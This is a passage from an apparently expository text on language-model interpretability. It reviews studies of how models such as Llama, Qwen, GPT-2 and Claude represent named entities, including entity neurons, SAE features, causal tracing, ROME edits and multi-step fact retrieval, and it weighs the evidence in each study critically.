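| Llama 3-8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One random vector per name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| A new random vector for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

In Llama 2-7B, the ambiguity score rises from 0.38 at layer 0, before the model has incorporated any context, to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of the two Georgias are mixed together at layer 0 but form separate groups by layer 8.

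Before measuring distances, Sakata and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to reduce each hidden state from thousands of numbers to 20. This method looks for the directions that best separate labelled groups, and the labels here were the entities themselves. The scores therefore measure how well the entities separate along directions chosen using the entity labels, which makes them closer to a probe's accuracy than to a description of how hidden states naturally group. FastText went through the same reduction and did worse, so the labels can't account for the whole result.

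The reason for the reduction is that random vectors do absurdly well in high dimensions. With 4,096 numbers per mention, they scored 0.99 on the full data set. This happens because each vector counts towards its own entity's centre. If every coordinate is independent with variance 1, the expected squared distance from a random vector with $d$ numbers to the average of a group of $n$ that includes it is

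$$d\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

while the expected squared distance to the average of $m$ unrelated vectors is $d(1+1/m)$. A vector is therefore likely to be nearest to its own centre even when the groups are meaningless, and the more dimensions there are, the more reliable this becomes.

Using twenty dimensions nearly removes the problem when thousands of entities compete, but apparently not when only the few that share a name do. Random vectors still score 0.67 on ambiguity, so we should compare the models' 0.8 to 0.9 with 0.67, not with zero. The same baseline applies to the rise across layers. Llama 2-7B already reaches 0.81 at layer 1, and much of that jump may only reflect that the vectors for "Georgia" are no longer identical. The models do distinguish entities that share a name, but by a smaller margin than the rise from 0.38 to 0.87 suggests.

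The variability scores don't have this problem, since random vectors score almost zero. But similar spelling can raise them, and FastText's score of 0.61 gives some idea of how much. GPT-2 scores barely higher than that, while the four larger models score clearly higher. In Llama 2-7B the score climbs more gradually than for ambiguity, from 0.29 at layer 0 to 0.47 at layer 1, 0.78 at layer 3 and 0.82 at layer 7, then declines to 0.64 at the last layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the later layers are used for predicting the next word, which depends on the sentence as well as the entity. A researcher who looked only at the last layer would underestimate how well the model connects different names for the same entity.

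They also tested whether the model can use the information in the hidden states. They asked Llama 2-13B "Does X refer to A or B?", where A might be San Diego and B San Francisco, and replaced the hidden state at "X" with one from a real mention of A or B. The wrong option was always the entity whose representation was closest to the correct one's. With hidden states from an early layer, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on entities with better-separated clusters, but the correlation was only 0.18.

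### The same question under another name

If a model fully recognised an entity under all its names, changing the name in a question wouldn't change the answer. Sakata and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-7B with 20 organisations that each have similar names and 20 that each have dissimilar names. They used the different names to ask when each organisation was founded and where it has its headquarters. The share of an organisation's names that produced the most common answer averaged 71% when the names were similar and 39% when they were dissimilar.

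Some of the inconsistent answers were close to each other. For example, the model gave 1847 as the founding year of the "Holy Cross Brothers" but 1845 for the "Brothers of Holy Cross". Sakata and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to confused representations. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes. An organisation with very different names may also have changed hands or moved, or its second name may rarely appear in text.

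Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They used Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that forward a reader from "NYT" to the article on The New York Times, and asked 13 models the same factual question under the article's title and under a redirected name. The test covered 14,672 facts and 15,888 redirected names. Differences in punctuation, capitals and accents did little harm. Aliases and abbreviations did more, and initials like "NYT" were especially difficult. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms.

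The official name didn't always produce the best answer. The same model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for "Pepillo II", the name he played under. It had evidently learned the fact but could retrieve it only with the nickname. Testing each fact under only one name will therefore miss some of what a model has learned.

Even so, a model doesn't seem to store a separate set of facts for each name. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in the training text of several models and how often the entity appeared under any name. If a model stored facts separately for each name, only the first count should affect its accuracy. But for questions that used the article's title, the title's frequency barely correlated with accuracy once they controlled for the total. For Pythia-12B, that partial correlation was −0.009, while the partial correlation between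 the total and accuracy, controlling for the title's frequency, was 0.148. So text about Pelé under his full name seems to help a model answer questions about "Pelé".

A correlation of 0.148 is small, though, and there are other explanations. Facts about an entity that often appears under many names probably also appear often, including in sentences that refer to it only as "he" or "the club". With that reservation, the evidence suggests that a model connects most of the text about a well-known entity, but connects some of its names poorly with the rest. For the natural abstraction account, this means two models could have read the same amount about a club and still differ in how much of it they connect.

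### Can one neuron stand for Obama?

Everything so far concerns whole hidden states, which many neurons help to produce. Yona and colleagues asked whether a single MLP neuron could encode an entity's identity. They call such a neuron an entity cell, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

To find candidates in Qwen2.5-7B, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as a number $z$ of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. The stability score of a neuron is then

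$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across the prompts scores 50. If the standard deviation is 5, it scores only 20. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that entity.

They did this for 200 popular entities, and for 99% of them the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. The two exceptions, "Power" and "Saw", are also ordinary English words. The method does not favour early layers, and the result fits the evidence from Sakata and colleagues that models work out which entity is meant in their early layers.

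A neuron that responds consistently to one entity can score highly even if it also responds to other entities. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per entity. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will give nearly equal activations on two prompts by chance, and a neuron with a mean of only 3 scores 90 if its standard deviation is 0.1. The ranking therefore only identifies candidates, and the case for entity cells depends on what happens when we change their activations.

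The suppression test multiplies a neuron's activation by factors as low as −3, as in the Obama example earlier. A neuron passes if recall about its own entity drops substantially, recall about control entities stays near normal, and the model still produces sensible text. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed. The neurons for China, Italy, Berlin and George Washington failed, even though these entities are famous.

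The test shows that the neuron's output vector has a specific connection with Obama and not with Trump. Yona and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall, which is a little too strong. Multiplying by −3 removes the neuron's contribution and also adds three times its opposite. A strong push away from Obama could prevent recall about him even if the model would have managed well enough without the neuron.

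The activation test works in the other direction. It replaces the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and sets the hidden state at "X" to an average over many entities. It then sets one entity's neuron to the value it normally takes for that entity, or to an amplified version of that value. An answer counts as correct if its first token is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

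There were 262 questions for the 131 neurons that had passed the suppression test, and the model could answer 109 of the questions by this standard when it saw the real name. Activating the entity's own neuron recovered the answer to 63.3% of those 109. Using the average hidden state alone recovered 1.8%, as did activating another entity's neuron. Activating one neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities with a usable question, and activating the top five raised this only to 42.

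The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% would be hard to explain if these neurons had nothing to do with their entities. But 63.3% probably overestimates how often one neuron is enough. For each entity, the researchers tried several strengths, up to 200 times the normal deviation from the average, and kept the best, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic. They scored only the first token, so "Michelle" counted as correct whatever followed. All the entities were popular, and most were paired with widely repeated facts. The test also excluded every neuron that had failed suppression. These results come from the model where the method worked best, and the evidence was weaker in the other six models they tried.

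### Madrid and Atlético de Madrid

Yona and colleagues propose that an entity cell gives access to a canonical identity, meaning one representation that a model reaches from any of the entity's names. They tested this on only three entities, by repeating the search with different names for each. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its expanded form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The Paris result is the most convincing evidence, since "Paris" shares no letters with its name in a non-Latin script.

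If each neuron stood for one entity, different entities should have different neurons. In the full list, nearly all of them do, with 197 distinct neurons for 200 entities. The exceptions are three pairs that each share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid (a city) and Atlético de Madrid (a football club), and Troy (a place) and Helen of Troy (a person).

In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token. The neurons may respond to the thing that the last word refers to, even when that word is part of a longer name for something else. This would explain why Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, which the simplest explanation, that the neurons detect only the final word, does not. The "Madrid" in "Atlético de Madrid" refers to the city, and the "Troy" in "Helen of Troy" refers to Troy, but the "Mexico" in "New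 Mexico" doesn't refer to the country. With only four pairs, this explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test on names like "Bank of England" and "New England".

Madrid and Atlético de Madrid both passed the suppression test with the same neuron. Passing shows only that the control entities were unaffected, so a neuron that passes can still carry more than one entity. Atlético de Madrid would have been a good control for Madrid. Qwen2.5-7B presumably does distinguish the city from the club, but it must use other parts of the model to do so.

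The canonical identity reading also explains little about how a model handles ambiguous names. A prompt like "The origin of Georgia" doesn't indicate whether it means the country or the US state. The 200 entities include works called *Up*, *Cars*, *Friends* and *Lost*, and nothing in "The origin of Up" suggests a film. The neurons for all four passed the suppression test, but the search never used these names in a context that made their meaning clear, so we can't tell whether it found neurons for the works or for the ordinary words. A better search would use sentences about each Georgia and look for a neuron that responds to only one of the two places. The evidence for entity cells so far supports the idea that different names can activate the same neuron, but it doesn't establish whether one name can activate different neurons depending on its meaning.

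### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

Some SAE features also seem to belong to single entities. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is the technical account of Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained three SAEs on hidden states from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest. It responds to pictures of the bridge, even though they trained the SAEs only on text. Pictures have no spelling, so this is even better evidence of a shared identity than "Paris" in several scripts.

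When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active, the text is almost always about the bridge. Weaker activations also occur on text about similar bridges, other monuments and nearby attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that most activations are weak. By Anthropic's own automated rating, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The critique compares naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid". One commenter replied that removing weak activations affects a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, which is a fair point but doesn't explain what the weak activations are for. It seems safest to say that strong activation of this feature stands for the bridge, and that weak activation often means something else or nothing we can identify.

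The Golden Gate Bridge feature is only part of how the model represents the bridge. The smallest dictionary also has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that somewhat fewer than 300 features were active on each token, on average. So the model represents a mention of the bridge as a sum of many features, most of which concern the kind of thing it is, its setting or the rest of the sentence. Anthropic reported that the features with directions close to the bridge feature's include those for Alcatraz Island, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*.

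Whether an entity gets its own feature depends partly on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues report that the rarer a concept is in text, the larger the dictionary has to be before a feature for it appears. A missing feature for a small town may therefore only mean that the dictionary was too small.

### One unit or many?

Whether one unit or many represent the bridge depends on what we count as a unit. The bridge feature is one direction, but Anthropic also reports that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts. Both can be true because a direction is a mixture of many coordinates. Counting coordinates makes sense only for MLP neurons, because two models' residual streams could differ by a rotation.

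One argument against every entity having its own neuron is that a model has too few neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) makes the general point that a network with more independent concepts than neurons can't give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly half a million MLP neurons, which have to handle grammar, arithmetic and program code as well as names, while a large collection of text contains millions of named things. Combinations of neurons are far more numerous than single neurons. A thousand neurons can form about 166 million different groups of three.

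Combinations can become ambiguous when a model represents several entities at once, as the earlier table of four cities shows. If a hidden state in Model B holds both Paris, (3, 1), and Milan, (−3, −1), by adding them, the result is (0, 0). Lyon and Rome also add up to (0, 0), so the two pairs can't be distinguished. Model A, with one neuron per city, doesn't have this problem. Entities that appear very often would benefit most from a neuron of their own, because they would otherwise cause the most confusion, while rare entities could share neurons with little confusion. This would fit the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities and still found no reliable neuron for about a third of them. Nobody has yet run the same tests on obscure entities.

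A representation could also be larger than one neuron but smaller than a whole hidden state. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that reproduces a given behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough to make a verb agree with its subject, which is as compact as the best sets of SAE features. When the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. These results make neurons look like more useful units than many researchers had assumed, although the effects came from groups of neurons rather than single ones.

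Yona and colleagues describe a single neuron as an access point to a model's information about Obama. They don't claim that the neuron contains that information. The neuron writes a vector into the residual stream at the position of the name, and later layers respond to that vector. One neuron could then be enough to trigger recall of a fact, even if the fact itself depends on many other parts of the network.

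## How does a model retrieve a fact about an entity?

A good model continues the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Apple isn't part of the name, so the model has to retrieve the connection from its parameters. Researchers usually describe this retrieval in three steps.

While the model processes the name, MLP blocks in the early layers add information about the company to the hidden state at "Music", the last token of the name. Researchers call this enrichment. Attention also brings information about the relation, in this case ownership, to the final position of the prompt. Then attention heads in later layers read the enriched state from the final position and raise the score of "Apple". (An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in an attention block, each with its own parameters.)

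*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls roughly this picture canonical. The picture is based on experiments from 2022 and 2023 with models of 1.5 to 6 billion parameters. Later work has mostly kept the outline but found the details to be much messier.

### Damaging a name and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing and applied it to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each prompt three times. The first run was normal, and they saved all the hidden states. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the name's tokens, which usually made the model lose the answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the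 noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run had the same noise, but the researchers put one of the saved hidden states back. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Across the 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the name after layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of MLP blocks at the last token of the name, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 when they restored only the output of attention.

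They also restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one from a higher layer still had most of its effect. So an early state matters mainly because of what later MLP blocks add to it, which a state from a higher layer already contains.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts. They hypothesised that each block takes in a state that identifies the entity and adds some memorised properties, and that attention later copies the accumulated properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

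### What collects at the name

If MLP blocks add facts about an entity to a hidden state, we should be able to find those facts in that state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) looked for them in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took the state at the last token of a name and converted it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. In GPT-J, the state for the quarterback Joe Montana gave high scores to "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". In GPT-2, the state for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, gave high scores to "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also to "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

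To measure this, they collected the less common words from Wikipedia passages about each entity and calculated what share of the state's 50 highest-scoring tokens were among them. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When they removed the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks at that position in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%. Removing attention output instead reduced it by less than 30%. The average of the name's initial token vectors scored only 4.1%, so the model adds most of this information as it runs.

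The measure counts associations rather than facts, so "Bangkok" would count for Sukarno if one of the passages mentioned a visit there. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that converting a state from the middle of a model into word scores is only approximate, especially in the early layers. But approximation alone is unlikely to explain why removing the MLP outputs lowers the measure so much more than removing the attention outputs.

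### From the name to the answer

Geva and colleagues then tested which layers move this information from the name to the final position. They blocked the final position from attending to the name over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. Blocking this attention in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the entity does.

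For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention block at the final position gave its highest score to the word that the model went on to predict, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. When attention did this, the same word ranked on average about 1,000th out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 in the scores from the name's hidden state. The enriched state for Beats Music might therefore favour "Apple" only slightly, along with hundreds of other words, and attention would then have to select it.

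This extraction depends on enrichment. Giving the attention blocks the name's state from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early states for the other words in the prompt reduced it less. But much of the improvement in extraction came from the first layer alone, so enrichment in later layers accounts for only part of the result.

Attention heads also seem to store some of the information themselves, rather than only moving facts stored in MLP blocks. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had parameters that linked a token of the entity's name directly to the answer. About 150 heads in GPT-2 had such links, mostly in the upper layers.

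### Adding up weak evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the last step more closely, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Because the residual stream is a sum and the final scoring step is nearly linear, they could calculate how much each head adds to the score of each word. They could also split each head's contribution into the part that comes from the name and the part that comes from the words for the relation.

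For a prompt like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four contributions to the score of "Italy":

- Subject heads read the name and add to the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country" and add to the scores of many countries, whatever the entity is.
- Mixed heads do both, and favour the correct answer over other countries.
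- MLP blocks at the final position add to the scores of many countries, much as relation heads do.

Chughtai and colleagues classify a head as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer comes from the name as from the relation, and as a relation head if more than ten times as much comes from the relation as from the name. They admit that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

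Here is an illustration with invented scores for only three possible answers.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the name | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A model turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With only the scores from the name, "Italy" has a probability of $e^2/(2e^2+1)$, or 47%, and ties with "Rome". With only the scores from the relation, it also has 47% and ties with "Spain". Adding the two sets of scores breaks both ties and gives "Italy" a probability of $e^4/(e^4+2e^2)$, or 79%.

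The model's other predictions fit this account. For the Colosseum prompt, Pythia-2.8B ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. We would expect a wrong country and a city to score highly if the model adds up associations, but not if it finds the entity's country and reports only that. Some subject heads also raise the score of "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

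The evidence comes from 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mostly with very common answers such as sports and countries. Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they didn't measure how much each mechanism matters overall.

They suggest that this mechanism may partly explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Enriching the state at A lets a head read B from it, but doesn't let a head read A from the state at B. For example, the state for the Space Needle can contain Seattle without the state for Seattle containing the Space Needle. They describe their evidence as indirect.

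### One linear map for each relation

A head reads an attribute by applying a fixed matrix to the hidden state, apart from some rescaling. Researchers can do something similar from outside the model. Both Chughtai and colleagues and later researchers cite a 2023 result by Hernandez and colleagues that attributes can be decoded from an entity's state with an approximately linear map. A map of this sort has the form

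$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r,$$

where $s$ is the hidden state at the last token of the name and $o$ is a vector that represents the attribute. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ belong to the relation $r$, so the same pair should turn the state for Michael Jordan into "basketball" and the state for Tom Brady into "football".

This works for many relations but not for all, and it can fail even when the hidden state contains the information. The invented Model B from the earlier table of cities shows why. Suppose that Paris and Milan have won some prize and the other two cities haven't. A linear score has the form $f(s) = w \cdot s + b$. As before, the states for Paris and Milan add up to (0, 0), and so do those for Lyon and Rome, so

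$$f(\text{Paris}) + f(\text{Milan}) = 2b = f(\text{Lyon}) + f(\text{Rome}).$$

No linear score can be positive for both winners and negative for the other two, because $2b$ would have to be both positive and negative. The four states are still all different, and an MLP block could easily compute who won. A linear score would work in Model A, which has one neuron per city.

### Inside the lookup

None of this explains how the MLP blocks get from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. A team of interpretability researchers spent the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work studying this question in Pythia-2.8B, using the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

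In one study of how a model recalls an athlete's sport, the first two attention layers bring the athlete's first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP blocks then turn the combined vectors into a state from which a linear probe can read the sport. With almost everything else removed, this small network still got the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

But the researchers couldn't explain the five blocks neuron by neuron. The simplest idea, that individual neurons detect "Michael" together with "Jordan" and write "basketball" directly, failed because the neurons that wrote the sport depended on earlier neurons that had already begun to combine the two names. Another idea was that the first few blocks give each full name an arbitrary code, which later blocks look up. In its strict form, this predicts that a probe for the sport should do no better than chance until the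 lookup begins, but the probe improved gradually from block to block.

The researchers came to think that there may be little to find in how the network looks up facts. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help a network work out that George Brett plays baseball, so it has to memorise each pair separately, and there is no reason to expect training to favour steps that a person could describe. Their data could also fit many different explanations, since they had only 1,500 facts and the five blocks contain about 50,000 neurons. They recommended treating the early blocks as a lookup table and studying its output. Entity cells are compatible with this view, since they may only trigger the lookup.

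### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis in another way, by changing the model's parameters. Their method, ROME, edits the matrix $W$ that one MLP block uses to write its output. If $k$ is the list of neuron activations at the last token of a name, the block writes $Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they first search for an output $v_*$ that produces this answer. They then replace $W$ with

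$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

where $C$ records how the neurons' activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ cancels the fraction and gives exactly $v_*$. For another entity with activations $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k)^\top k'$, which should be small if the two sets of activations are sufficiently different. On a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

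Hase and colleagues tested whether this is good evidence that the edited block stores the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates that fact. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

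Tracing was almost useless for predicting whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to other layers still changed them.

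ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so most of the variation probably came from the last layer's low score. Tracing may therefore have explained little because there was little variation to explain. But they also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

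A successful edit at some layer is weak evidence that the layer stored the original fact, because every block adds to the same residual stream and a large enough addition from one block can override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to. They still think causal tracing reveals where hidden states carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene to change it.

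### Several routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation for this mismatch from two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 facts per model, such as that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German. They first froze the state at the entity's name after a given layer, so that all later layers received the same state. The earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly shows when it had processed the name enough to do so. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

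They then looked for the layers the model needed to reach that point. They passed Merkel's state directly from one chosen layer to the next, and gave the skipped layers states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact. A typical fact needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, so no single layer retrieved it. In Qwen, 78.6% of these paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama, so the word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen much better.

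When Hochman and colleagues let the search use deeper layers, they found a second path for more than 80% of the facts in each model. These paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. If retrieving a fact takes several steps, an edit can succeed by disrupting one of them, even if the information comes from elsewhere. This would explain the results of Hase and colleagues, but Hochman and colleagues didn't test it by editing. It is also unclear whether models use the deeper paths when nobody intervenes.

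Another test gave the later layers only the final state from the shorter path and replaced all the earlier states at the name with ones from the other prompt. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. For these facts, the models also needed states from earlier layers, so a researcher who saves the hidden state at only one layer may miss part of what the model uses.

### Do other models use the same parts?

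In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiments on 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, causal tracing again pointed to early MLP blocks. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring the output of early attention layers also had a large effect. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in those layers.

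Their own second test gives some reason for doubt. They restored the hidden state but held either attention or the MLP block at its noisy output, in the layers where each had seemed most important. The table shows how much this reduced the recovery.

| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

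By this test, Qwen depends on its MLP blocks about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues reply that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a single blocked layer. They therefore removed the output of five consecutive layers at a time, and removing early attention did substantial damage in Qwen.

But early attention also combines the parts of a name. If information about "Barack" never reaches the position of "Obama", the MLP blocks can't look up the right person, even if they store all the facts. Removing attention would then harm recall, and restoring it would help, even if the attention layers stored no facts. This reading fits all three experiments, though they don't establish it. It would mean that the models differ less in where they store facts than in how much they rely on attention to assemble names.

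Models that accept images are a useful comparison because a picture has no name to assemble. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the usual two retrieval sites in every language model it tested, one in the early layers at the name and one in the middle and late layers at the end of the prompt. When a picture replaced the name, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still used both sites, but models in the LLaVA family, which add image input to an existing language model, used only the late one. The underlying language models can look up facts in early MLP blocks when given a name, so the facts must be there. The LLaVA models apparently don't convert the picture early enough into a form those blocks can use.

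### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Some questions require one fact to find another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first retrieve Texas and then its capital, Austin. Alternatively, it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Many of these features respond to recognisable concepts. By tracing how the features affect one another, they found that "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features lead the model to answer "Austin".

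The researchers then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it named things that aren't capitals. The best evidence comes from suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, which made the model answer "Sacramento". If the model had used only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state shouldn't have produced the capital of California. When the researchers substituted places that aren't American states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

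Lindsey and colleagues also found what seems to be a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the two-step route. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that models might answer such questions by addition. "Dallas" could raise the scores of everything Texan and "capital" the scores of all capitals, so Austin, which is both, would score highest. A model can combine these methods by adding their results.

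This is only one prompt, and the researchers chose it because their method worked on it. They say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. But Arora and colleagues found a similar step from city to state in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so the step isn't unique to Claude or to one way of finding features.

### A bundle of attributes

These experiments suggest that a model represents a familiar entity as a bundle of attributes, which it builds at the name and then selects from using the rest of the prompt. This makes sense because the model processes the name before the words that specify which attribute is needed. The state at "Music" can't depend on later words, so the same state has to be useful for "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats Music was founded in", and any other continuation.

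When the question comes before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model could retrieve only the attribute it needs. Hochman and colleagues found no strong difference between question-first and name-first prompts, but they had few name-first prompts. Some attention heads retrieve "basketball" even when the question is about Michael Jordan's country, which suggests that the model doesn't strictly limit retrieval to the relevant attribute.

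The bundle may not include the entity's name. Hochman and colleagues tried to make the model write out an entity's full name from the states along each path. They succeeded for only 12.9% of the shorter paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, although the model could retrieve the facts in every case. Morand and colleagues had much more success with other models, but they trained a vector to do this, so Hochman's low figures may partly reflect a weaker method. Even so, a model can apparently retrieve the right attributes from a state when we can't recover which entity the state represents.

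The state at an entity's name also doesn't contain every fact the model can produce about the entity. Some attributes come from attention heads, which connect them to the entity as they read the state. Two models could therefore answer the same questions about Paris, one because its state at "Paris" contains the answers and the other because its heads supply them. Comparing only the states would make these models look more different than they are.

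## How does a model tell the entities it knows from those it does not?

A model can assemble a set of attributes only for an entity that appeared in its training text. Basic training doesn't teach it to stop when it has nothing to retrieve, because a text that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" almost certainly continues with a sport. Anthropic's researchers gave this opening, with an invented name, to Claude 3.5 Haiku as plain text, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same model the question as a chat assistant, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a person. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. To avoid one, the model needs some internal signal that the name is unfamiliar.

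### Sorting names by what the model gets right

Ferrando and colleagues looked for this sign among the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 34,734 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They had each model complete several facts about each entity, such as a film's director or a city's country. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess can still put an entity in the wrong group.

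They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of a feature for known entities is

$$s = (\text{share of known names on which it is active}) - (\text{share of unknown names on which it is active}),$$

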